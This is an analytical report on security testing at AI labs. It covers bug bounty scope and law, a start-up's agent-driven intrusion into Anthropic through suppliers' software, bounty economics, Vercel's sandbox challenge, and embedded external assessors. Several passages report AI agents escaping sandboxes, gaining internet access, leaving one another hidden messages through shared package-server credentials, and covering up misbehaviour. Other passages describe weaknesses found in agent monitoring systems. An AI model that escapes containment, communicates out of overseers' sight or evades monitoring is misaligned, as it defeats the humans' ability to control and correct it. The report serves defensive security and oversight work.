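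A lab can only give researchers permission to test what it controls. If it keeps its personnel records in a program that another firm hosts, for example, it can let a researcher check whether it has given too many employees access to the records. But it can't authorise an attack on the hosting firm's servers, which may also hold the records of hundreds of other customers. Google told researchers in its bounty rules that it could not authorise testing of sites that vendors or partners ran for it, and would not reward reports about them. OpenAI's 2023 rules were a little more permissive. Researchers could look for confidential OpenAI information exposed on outside services, but could not test the security of those services.

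In December 2025, Microsoft announced that it would now reward reports of critical flaws affecting its online services, whoever had written the code, and would help to get them repaired. This gives researchers one less reason to ignore a supplier's software, but they still need the supplier's permission if they test its live systems rather than a copy of the program.

The same problem affects agent tool environments, which often connect one company's model to another company's service. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reported that the security firm Alt Security had found dozens of flaws in software built around MCP, including a way past security checks in software from Amazon Web Services. The firm said vendors had fixed the five flaws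 it had identified publicly, but that many of those it had reported privately were still unfixed. Anthropic does not control these products and cannot offer safe harbour for tests of them. OpenAI's safety bounty requires anyone testing MCP risks to comply with third parties' terms of service, so a supplier that bans security testing can in effect narrow the bounty's scope.

### How the law treats good-faith research

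A company's promise does not bind prosecutors. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a federal crime to access computers without authorisation in many circumstances. The Supreme Court narrowed the act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that people who are entitled to obtain information do not exceed their authorised access merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. The ruling helps a researcher who breaks a website's terms while using an ordinary account, but not one who gets into files that the account should not be able to open.

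In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors to decline cases against good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. To qualify, a person must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use the results mainly to improve security. The policy does not require the owner's consent, so it can cover research that no bounty program has authorised. But it is only guidance, which a later administration can withdraw and state prosecutors do not have to follow. Companies can also still bring civil claims under the act if they meet its conditions, such as a minimum loss.

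British researchers have had less protection. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to try to gain access to programs or data while knowing that the access is unauthorised. At the end of 2025 the act contained no defence for security research. That December the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defence for researchers who meet certain safeguards. Without such a defence, researchers depend on permission from whoever is entitled to control the access, or on prosecutors deciding that a case would not be in the public interest.

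A researcher who attacks a lab through its supplier may therefore need permission from both companies. In October 2026 a security start-up got into Anthropic through a supplier.

### The Cathedral dispute

Under Anthropic's public program for vulnerability reports, Cathedral carried out an exercise in which its AI agents entered Anthropic's business systems. Cathedral was only months old at the time. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency founded it. Cathedral announced the results on 26 October. The Washington Post had obtained a draft of its report.

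The agents reached parts of Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems. Cathedral said they had found salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. The exposed systems also held business contacts at some customers and partners, and basic user account records, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Post's reporting. Anthropic said the agents had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, the source code of its AI systems or the model weights.

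The intrusion was therefore not a failure of weight security, but the meetings and messages may have contained research ideas that a competitor could use without the weights.

Cathedral said that its agents had needed less than 12 hours. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reported Anthropic's claim that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before it turned to business software from other firms. Both accounts could be true if the 12 hours covers only the successful attempt. That would suggest that Anthropic's own software withstood several days of attack by agents, while its suppliers' software was breached in less than 12 hours.

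Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. That is better than in the summer, when Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations for months without anyone noticing. But Anthropic did not say how much of the activity its monitoring had missed, or whether the agents had already read the salary data and Slack messages when the alert came. It found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws. It switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed their fixes, and informed federal officials.

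Anthropic also accused Cathedral of breaking the bounty rules and of failing to disclose everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral replied that it had kept access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with good research practice. The published accounts do not identify the rule. Under Anthropic's rules of May 2026, researchers must not read or use data and communications on its systems unless the access is inadvertent, and must include any such access in the report. Access to salary records and Slack messages is hard to reconcile with the limit on reading data, although a finder may have to open something to prove that it is exposed. Only the two companies have the logs that would show whether Cathedral reported all of its access.

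The companies also disagreed about how significant the findings were. Cathedral argued in its draft that ordinary business software could endanger the country's most sensitive technology. Anthropic thought this exaggerated the national security implications. Both companies had money at stake. According to 凤凰网, Cathedral sells security tools to government and business and had raised $160 million, while Anthropic was less than a month from its stock market listing.

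The most useful outside opinion came from Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, who reviewed the draft at the Post's request. He concluded that the researchers had found a significant problem. In his view, connecting outside applications to company systems creates risks almost everywhere, but Anthropic had fallen short in managing its suppliers. Stamos works for another AI company, so he is not entirely detached, but his assessment fits the undisputed facts. Both sides agree that the agents got in through suppliers' software and that Anthropic had to disable that software until it was repaired.

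### What a clearer scope would have changed

Anthropic's May rules cover the testing of "Anthropic's systems", but their general terms do not specify whether that includes an account in software that another company runs. The rules do provide for a small discretionary reward when a third party fixes a reported flaw, so Anthropic evidently expected some reports about suppliers. Cathedral could reasonably have read this as encouragement, but not as permission from the suppliers.

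Anthropic could have excluded all suppliers' software. Cathedral would then have had to stop after failing against Anthropic's own systems, or continue without any claim to safe harbour. The exclusion would have made breaches of the rules easier to judge, but it might have left the flaws in place for attackers to exploit. The suppliers' other customers would also have lost the benefit of Cathedral notifying the suppliers after the exercise.

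A better scope would separate the parts that Anthropic controls from those its suppliers control. It could allow researchers to test Anthropic's settings, user permissions and the connections between applications, but require them to stop when they reach a flaw in a supplier's own code. Going further would require the supplier's consent, perhaps through a testing clause in its contract with Anthropic. This scope might not have authorised what Cathedral did, because the agents exploited flaws in the suppliers' software, but Cathedral would have known where to stop and whom to ask.

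The argument over data is easier to prevent. Anthropic could place dummy salary records and chat messages in each system and accept a copy of one as proof of access. Researchers would then not need to open real records. The rules could also require every report to include a complete log of the agents' actions. Agents produce such logs readily, and Anthropic could compare them with its own logs to settle whether a firm had disclosed all its testing.

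Publication would still have been difficult, because the May rules required Cathedral to get Anthropic's written confirmation before telling a newspaper or the government about a flaw. Neither side has made clear whether Anthropic gave it. A fixed date after which a finder may publish would have removed the need for confirmation, but announcing a flaw before a supplier has finished fixing it could still expose that supplier's customers. Cathedral left the suppliers' names out of its announcement for security reasons, so their customers cannot tell from it whether they were affected.

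## Do bug bounties find these flaws, and what should they pay?

Permission gives researchers legal cover but no pay for the weeks a difficult search can take. A bug bounty pays only those who find something. Bounties have long been used in ordinary software, where they have turned up many vulnerabilities at modest cost, but they have a much shorter record in isolation infrastructure.

### Evidence from ordinary software

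*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined about three years of bounty payments for Chrome and Firefox. Google had paid roughly $580,000 for 501 flaws in Chrome, and Mozilla roughly $570,000 for 190 flaws in Firefox. These made up 28% of the vulnerabilities fixed in Chrome over that period and 24% of those fixed in Firefox. Each program cost about as much as one full-time security engineer, who would be very unlikely to have found as many flaws.

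Mozilla paid a flat $3,000 per flaw in Firefox. Google's rewards for flaws in Chrome depended on severity and averaged about $1,160, so Google got over two and a half times as many flaws for the same money. The researchers thought the chance of an occasional large reward might attract people, as a lottery does. Two browsers are too few to establish that, because Chrome and Firefox also differed in many other ways.

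Bounties seem to work best when they are new. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programs on HackerOne. Within a program, each further flaw was harder to find than the last, and rewards did not rise fast enough to make up for it, so researchers had good reason to move to new programs, where easy flaws remained. For example, researchers found 14 flaws within 24 hours of OpenAI opening its first bounty, according to Pringle (2023), in *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'*.

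Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for Good*, used a larger HackerOne dataset and found no significant loss of reports at existing programs when new ones opened, but found that programs receive fewer valid reports as they age. A lab that leaves the same bounty running for years should expect valid reports to decline, whether or not its systems have become safer.

The same study estimated that, for a typical program, a 10% rise in rewards brought only 1% to 2% more valid reports, which suggests that many researchers work for reputation, practice or enjoyment as well as money. Pay may matter more for the most serious flaws. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) examined what happened after Google raised its rewards in July 2024, by up to 200% in the highest tier. Google received more high-value reports, partly because experienced researchers shifted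 their attention and partly because skilled newcomers joined.

An earlier Google program is more relevant because it paid for breaking the isolation between workloads that share a machine. In November 2021 Google raised these rewards to between $31,337 and $50,337, and over the next three months it received nine submissions and paid out more than $175,000. Vela (2022), who announced the results for Google, called the increase a success and raised the maximum again, to $91,337. He gave no count for the months before the increase, so its effect is uncertain, but nine submissions about such widely used software is a useful result.

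Most of this evidence predates AI agents that can search for flaws on their own. It also comes largely from software that outsiders could download or reach over the internet, which they can't do with a lab's internal sandboxes.

### OpenAI's new rewards

In November 2026 OpenAI raised its bug bounties to encourage independent researchers to look for flaws in its software. A critical flaw in a core product, such as ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex, can earn a base award of up to $30,000. An exceptional critical flaw can earn up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

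OpenAI had already raised its maximum award from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025. The bigger change is to ordinary awards, where the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average. Few researchers can count on an exceptional finding, so this will probably influence their choice of target more than the maximum does.

OpenAI multiplies the base award for a high-quality report, reasoning that a reliable proof of concept (a working demonstration of the flaw) helps engineers isolate the problem, see when an attacker could exploit it and judge the damage. Researchers who keep contributing earn larger bonuses through a five-tier loyalty scheme. OpenAI will also run short campaigns, with their own bonus pools, for newly launched features. This is sensible because bounty programs receive fewer reports as they age.

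The company also applied the new ranges to reports it had not yet rewarded, and topped up awards from the previous 30 days. If other labs do the same, researchers who expect rewards to rise will have less reason to delay a report.

The new bounty amounts would have done little about the escapes of summer 2026, because paying more does not give outsiders access to OpenAI's internal package server. OpenAI is also planning a security sprint with outside researchers (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*).

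### What other escapes earn

The best public prices for sandbox escapes come from Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers attack up-to-date products live, within a time limit. Its organiser, the Zero Day Initiative, buys the flaws and discloses them to the vendors. In Berlin in May 2026, a researcher from the security firm DEVCORE combined four flaws to escape the sandbox of Microsoft's Edge browser (Zero Day Initiative, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, 2026). Security Point Break (2026) reported the prize as $175,000.

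At the same event, the team STARLabs earned $200,000 for an attack on VMware ESX, which runs many virtual machines on one computer. A virtual machine imitates a complete computer in software, and cloud companies use it to keep customers' systems separate. The technology site AnIntent reported that the sum included a $50,000 bonus for running code across the boundary between customers.

These prizes are exceptional. The 2026 contest paid $1,298,250 for 47 zero-days, or about $27,600 each (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*). The 2025 average was about $38,500, calculated from the reported totals (Childs, 2025, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*). Seven of the 28 zero-days in 2025 came from the AI category. In 2026, contestants broke Codex three times, each time in a different way, after another attempt ran out of time on the first day. Public competitions can therefore find flaws in agent tool environments,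 at least in those that customers can install.

AI labs also pay for behavioural flaws, sometimes more than for ordinary security flaws. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards to $50,000. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for new jailbreaks, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. But OpenAI's safety bounty, which opened in March 2026 and covers hijacked agents, has a maximum reward of $7,500, the journalist Tom Quinn reported.

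| Payer | Flaw | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety bounty | Safety flaw in an agent product | Up to $7,500 |
| OpenAI, security bounty | Critical flaw in a core product | Up to $30,000 before bonuses |
| Anthropic | New jailbreak | Up to $35,000 |
| OpenAI, biology bounty | Universal jailbreak | $50,000 |
| Vercel, August 2026 | Access to another customer's data from a sandbox | Up to $50,000 |
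| Google, 2022 | Break in kernel or container isolation | $20,000 to $91,337 |
| OpenAI, security bounty | Exceptional critical flaw | Up to $172,000 with bonuses |
| Pwn2Own, 2026 | Escape from the Edge browser's sandbox | $175,000 paid |
| Pwn2Own, 2026 | Attack on VMware ESX across customers | $200,000 paid |

The contest prizes are for complete, working attacks on products that many organisations use. A flaw in one company's service affects fewer people, which justifies some of the difference in payouts. But that argument fails if the flaw is in a widely used component, as it was in Vercel's challenge.

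### Vercel's sandbox challenge

Vercel, a cloud company, sells sandboxes for running code, including code written by AI agents. After the escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic, it invited anyone to try to break out of its sandboxes in a HackerOne challenge that ran from 18 August to 1 September 2026 (Vercel, 2026). The prize pool was up to $1 million, with awards ranging from $1,000 for a minor flaw to $50,000 for one that let an attacker read or change another customer's data. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, told the trade publication The Stack that he wanted to bring transparency to "what frontier models can and cannot do" against real safeguards.

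Each Vercel sandbox runs in its own small virtual machine, and a firewall outside the machine limits which addresses the code can contact. Vercel offered to pay researchers who defeated either barrier in a live demonstration. Escaping an inner container (a lighter form of separation) while remaining inside the virtual machine did not qualify, because Vercel does not rely on the container for security.

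The challenge uncovered at least one major flaw. Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai found it in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on Vercel's host computers. The flaw let code inside a sandbox read the host's memory. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reported that Yibelo had shown this on Vercel's live service. On his own machines, set up to match Vercel's, he also crashed the host and took control of it. The kernel's maintainers rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10.

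Yibelo mainly used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for reasoning, but people directed the work and checked the interesting results on real systems. Rauch confirmed the discovery on 3 October. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) relayed a report that Vercel had paid $50,000. It placed the flaw in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, but the later, more detailed account places it in the kernel's networking code.

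Vercel's reported $50,000 reward was a bargain, if the figure is right, because it paid for a repair that benefits many other companies. Almost every large cloud separates its customers using the same layer of Linux. A single company may therefore offer too little, since it pays the whole reward but receives only part of the benefit. Labs that depend on the same kernel could correct this by contributing to a joint reward.

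### What a challenge with few findings proves

No entrant in the challenge demonstrated access to customers' private data, according to a Vercel statement reported by The Hacker News. That is reassuring, because with so much money on offer, someone would probably have found a careless mistake in the service. But the result applies only to the version people tested and the kinds of attack they tried.

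A lack of findings is more reassuring when many capable teams took part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sandbox has one serious flaw and that each capable team has a 10% chance of finding it in two weeks. The chance that five teams all miss it is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With 30 teams, it falls to about 4%. Organisers who want people to draw conclusions from a lack of findings should therefore publish how many experienced teams took part and roughly how long they worked. The calculation also assumes that the teams search independently, but teams that rely on the same AI model may all overlook the same flaw.

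A challenge can leave flaws unfixed. On 12 October, six weeks after this one closed, the start-up AIR announced another flaw in Vercel Sandbox, which let an agent send data to an address that the firewall was supposed to block. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reported that the flaw appeared to be longstanding and that Vercel still needed time to find a fix. The firewall was one of the two barriers that Vercel had asked people to attack, but it is unclear whether anyone had submitted this flaw during the challenge.

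In November, researchers disclosed a separate flaw, this one in KVM. They had used it to read 127 gigabytes of memory from a host at the cloud company DigitalOcean, according to The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026). The flaw affects computers with AMD processors and a particular virtualisation feature, so it may never have threatened Vercel. Still, a widely trusted barrier had at least one serious flaw beyond those publicised in the summer.

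### What a researcher can expect to earn

A researcher deciding whether to enter a bounty has to weigh the reward against the likelihood of getting nothing. The expected return per hour is

(*p* × (1 − *d*) × (1 − *r*) × *R* − *c*) ÷ *h*

where *p* is the chance of finding a real flaw, *d* the chance that someone else has already reported it, *r* the chance that the vendor rejects an original report, *R* the average payment for an accepted report, *c* the cost of equipment and computing, and *h* the hours spent.

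A hypothetical bounty advertises $50,000 for a sandbox escape but pays $30,000 on average, because the vendor considers some escapes less serious than others. A researcher expects to spend 200 hours looking, with a 10% chance of finding a flaw. If they find one, there is a 25% chance that it is a duplicate, and if it isn't, a 20% chance that the vendor rejects it. The chance of being paid is 0.10 × 0.75 × 0.80, or 6%, so the expected income is $1,800, or $9 an hour. The table shows how this changes with the terms and the tools.

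| Case | Chance of finding a flaw | Chance of a duplicate | Average payment | Costs | Hours | Expected return per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original terms | 10% | 25% | $30,000 | $0 | 200 | $9 |
| Payment doubled | 10% | 25% | $60,000 | $0 | 200 | $18 |
| Lab supplies a copy to test | 30% | 25% | $30,000 | $0 | 200 | $27 |
| AI tools that few rivals have | 10% | 25% | $30,000 | $500 | 40 | $32.50 |
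| AI tools that everyone has | 10% | 60% | $30,000 | $500 | 40 | $11.50 |

Giving researchers a working copy of the sandbox helps more here than doubling the payment, if the copy does triple their chance of success. AI tools make the search much more attractive to the first people who use them well, but duplicate reports take away most of that gain once everybody has the tools.

Suppose the same researcher could earn $100 an hour as a consultant. To match that, the average payment under the original terms would have to be about $333,000, more than any reward in the earlier table. The lab could instead pay the researcher $20,000 for the 200 hours. Its expected cost would be the same, because 6% of $333,000 is $20,000, but the researcher would no longer risk earning nothing. However, the lab would have to choose people it trusted and accept that most of them would find nothing.

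For product sandboxes and shared components, labs should probably offer close to what contests pay for a complete escape, perhaps $150,000 to $200,000, and supply test copies. Where researchers are very unlikely to succeed, paying for their time makes more sense than raising the prize further. Some researchers will accept less because a famous finding brings them business, but labs should not rely on that for their most important barriers.

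### Low payouts and self-interested judges

Critics of bounties point out that companies advertise large sums and pay much less. Microsoft's 2025 hacking contest for its cloud and Copilot products offered up to $4 million, drew more than 600 submissions and paid a little over $1.6 million, according to Microsoft's *Zero Day Quest 2025* (2025). In 2026 the contest paid $2.3 million from a $5 million pool, and researchers found more than 80 high-impact flaws, according to OffSeq's *Microsoft Paid Out $2.3 Million at Zero Day Quest 2026 Hacking Contest*.

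A prize pool is a limit on spending, and Vercel would have had to pay 20 maximum awards to exhaust its own. Money may go unspent because the products were sound, too few skilled people entered or the judges were strict, so an unspent pool does not prove that a company was stingy. Outsiders could distinguish these causes more easily if companies published the number of reports they received, the number they accepted and the median award. Researchers could also use those figures to make their own calculations more realistic.

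The judging is a more serious problem, because a vendor usually decides whether a flaw in its own product is real and how severe it is, and a lower rating saves it money and embarrassment. Vercel's own staff set the severity in its challenge, although HackerOne hosted the program. They seem to have been generous in Yibelo's case, since Vercel reportedly paid the full $50,000 even though the terms reserved the maximum for access to another customer's data, which nobody had demonstrated. But Rauch had promised publicly to share the findings, and a company handling a private report is under less pressure.

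Independent triage would remove much of the conflict. At Pwn2Own, contestants must demonstrate a working attack to the organiser, which judges each attempt. A lab could similarly let a bounty platform or an outside security firm settle disputed ratings, and commit in advance to paying whatever the outside judge decides. The judge would sometimes need confidential details of the lab's systems, so this would take more preparation than an ordinary appeal.

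Labs should also pay finders to retest the repair. The Linux change that dealt with Yibelo's flaw was deliberately partial, and its author called it "a defence in depth measure". Someone who has spent weeks on a flaw is well placed to notice what a partial repair leaves open. A modest fee would give the finder a reason to look again after receiving the main award.

### Floods of AI-written reports

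Higher rewards attract bad reports as well as good ones, and AI has made bad reports almost effortless to write. In July 2026 the code-hosting company GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, 2026). Google paused some reports about open-source software. HackerOne had a record third quarter, up 22% on the second (CoinLab, *Bug bounty platforms use AI to triage a flood of AI-made reports*, 2026).

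Too many reports delay the good ones. If a team can read 50 reports a day and receives 500, a report of a real sandbox escape may wait more than a week before anyone opens it. Private schemes shorten the queue by admitting only selected researchers, but they shut out unknown people with good findings. This matters because skilled newcomers contributed to the improvement Google saw after its 2024 increase.

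Requiring proof works better than banning AI, because the best-known finding of Vercel's challenge came from a researcher who relied heavily on a model. Vercel refused reports based only on reading code and required researchers to show that they could get past the barrier. Google's isolation program similarly required them to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, from the system they were attacking. A program can check a flag in seconds, and a false report will fail that check however well it is written.

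Isolation flaws suit this method unusually well, because a sandbox is meant to keep certain things out of reach. The exception is a flaw that would do damage when demonstrated. Yibelo could not responsibly have crashed Vercel's live hosts, because that would have taken down every other sandbox on them. A separate test copy, with a flag inside and no customers, would let researchers prove such flaws safely.

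Platforms are also using AI to sort reports. HackenProof, a bounty platform that mainly serves cryptocurrency companies, now triages 70% of submissions without a human and aims to reach 85% by the end of 2026. Automation may be the only way to keep up, but it can reject a real flaw that looks unfamiliar. For a sandbox escape, the safest rule is to let software confirm a flag and have a person read any report that includes a working demonstration but fails the automatic check.

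## Who can test the systems that outsiders never see?

Vercel could invite outsiders to attack its sandboxes because it already rents them to the public. To have its internal sandboxes tested this way, a lab would first have to let testers into its internal network, where they might reach unreleased models, source code and staff accounts. It could give them a separate copy instead, but the copy might lack a forgotten network rule or shared password that makes the real installation unsafe.

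Weight storage is even harder to open to public testing. The most convincing way to prove that someone can steal the weights is to steal them, and no lab will offer anonymous people a reward for that. A lab could store a dummy file of the same size and ask testers to copy it out, which would also show whether its monitoring detects such a large transfer. The testers would still need a starting point inside the network.

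The lab therefore has to choose its testers. It can use its own red team (staff who attack a system with the owner's consent to find weaknesses), firms it hires, its own models, and embedded assessors.

| Tester | Access | Independence | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff red team | Potentially everything, including settings and source code | Low, since the lab employs them | What the lab approves |
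| Hired firm | What the contract covers | Moderate, since the lab is a paying customer | Usually none without the lab's consent |
| The lab's own models | What the lab gives them, at any hour | Low | None; the lab decides |
| Embedded assessors | Agreed models, records and staff | Higher, though the lab still controls access | Their own reports, subject to redactions and sometimes delays |

### Testing against RAND's security levels

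The amount of testing that weight storage needs depends on who might attack it. RAND's 2024 report on model weights defined five security levels, each meant to withstand a stronger attacker than the one before. The first three columns below summarise RAND's definitions, and the last gives the kind of test that each attacker calls for.

| Level | Attacker | Rough limit of the attacker's effort | A realistic test |
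|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Automated scans and basic checks |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Skilled outsiders, as in a bounty |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | A hired team that starts with an employee's account |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking units | 100 people, a year, $10 million | A long campaign that also covers suppliers, hardware and buildings |
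| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Work with government agencies that know such operations |

A public bounty can test little beyond level 2. Few researchers will spend several months and $1 million for a chance at OpenAI's maximum reward of $172,000. A bounty also doesn't give them an employee's account to start from, even though insiders are among the people most likely to reach the weights. RAND advised labs to hire outside red teams that realistically imitate the attackers they expect, and to reduce the number of people who can access the weights. These recommendations conflict slightly, because every tester with inside access is another person whose account an attacker could steal.

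### Staff and hired firms

OpenAI announced in March 2025 that SpecterOps, a security firm, was carrying out continuous simulated attacks on its infrastructure, including its corporate, cloud and production environments. OpenAI has also used a second firm, Hacktron. The SpecterOps announcement does not mention the research environment from which agents escaped in the summer of 2026. Either the exercise left that environment out and was too narrow, or the testers missed flaws that models later found while working on something else.

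Some of the summer's problems did not require a zero-day. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had given its agents shared login details for Artifactory, its package server, and the agents used them to leave one another messages without exploiting any vulnerability. A red team that asked what an agent could do with those details might have noticed the risk before May. A bug bounty would probably have paid nothing for reporting it, because the software was working as designed.

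A tester could have caught the misconfiguration in Anthropic's test machines even more easily, just by trying to open an outside web page. Irregular built the machines' environment, and a firm that sets up a test should not be the only one to check that the environment is isolated.

Hired testers can seldom tell the public what they found. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside evaluators of its models. The evaluators needed written approval to publish, and they had to keep both their work and the contract terms confidential. Security firms commonly accept similar limits. These limits are reasonable while a flaw remains unfixed, but they make outsiders more likely to hear about clean results than bad ones.

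### Models that attack their own containment

OpenAI now uses its strongest models as testers. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company moved frontier training and evaluation into offline environments, then used a large amount of computing power to have agents attack the boundaries. The agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. The following month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described this testing as continual.

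The company had good reason to go further than its July repairs. It had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

Telling agents to look for a way out would probably have caught more of the Artifactory flaws than any other method. OpenAI's agents found several of them while trying to do well on tests, so agents given that instruction and plenty of time should have found at least some of the same ones. Agents can also repeat the search whenever an engineer changes a setting, which would be very expensive to have people do.

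A model may share the blind spots of the model it is meant to contain, or find a way out and not report it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, argued in October that companies should treat the tools that record models' activity as security-critical infrastructure, because AIs are starting to cover up misbehaviour.

A lab can check for both problems by planting flaws. If engineers hide 20 flaws and the agents report 15, the agents have missed a quarter of them, and perhaps a larger share of the real ones, since planted flaws tend to be simpler. Using another company's model for some of the tests would also help, if the lab will let that model into its network.

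Testing will still miss things, so OpenAI has made it easier to halt a run. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the November account, explains that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research jobs, a central system can also cut off the model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In July, responders took hours to work out what was happening before they stopped anything, so the automatic stop will probably save more time than the 35-second limit.

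### What embedded assessors may see and publish

Outside evaluators used to test mainly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluator and benefits from this conclusion, but the dates support it, since agents were already leaving one another notes during training runs in May.

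Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require redactions.

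For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers when a finding depended heavily on redacted material. This is much better than a secret veto, but readers still have to take a good deal on trust.

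In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access. The agreements the company announced on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are narrower.

| Assessor and lab | Subject | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, including how far AI is speeding up research | No veto, but Anthropic can redact non-public information |
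| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Redactions of confidential information, and special rules for what staff say |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably its monitoring | Redactions of confidential information, and possible delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Redactions, and no results about models used only inside the company |
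| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some |

(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.)

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its report *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the pilot's publication terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so.

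Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment beyond computing costs and equipment. The full, unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes, so people with authority over the company will see even the results that the public can't.

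*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors also include a period for the company to fix findings before publication. This delay makes sense for a flaw that engineers can repair. It is harder to justify for a general conclusion that the company's monitoring is weak, because publishing that conclusion gives attackers little help and the weakness may take months to fix.

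Critics have focused on access to staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (MPR News, 2026) reported both Von Arx's criticism and OpenAI's reply.

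Even so, the assessors' position has improved in a year. Under the 2025 contracts, OpenAI approved what evaluators published. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that in METR's pilot with AI companies in early 2026, the companies also decided which non-public information could appear. But the assessors gained the right to tell readers about missing evidence.

### Is infrastructure security part of their job?

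Outside assessors mostly don't test sandboxes or weight security. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the subjects as model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. None of the four organisations is assigned to try to break out of a sandbox or copy the weights. METR's published work at Anthropic under the new arrangement is about the pace of research.

Monitoring is the exception, and the results there suggest that more testing would be worthwhile. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported that one person from METR and another from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, had also found new vulnerabilities in a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. The companies had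 probably not tested these systems very hard, since one or two outsiders with inside access found the vulnerabilities so quickly.

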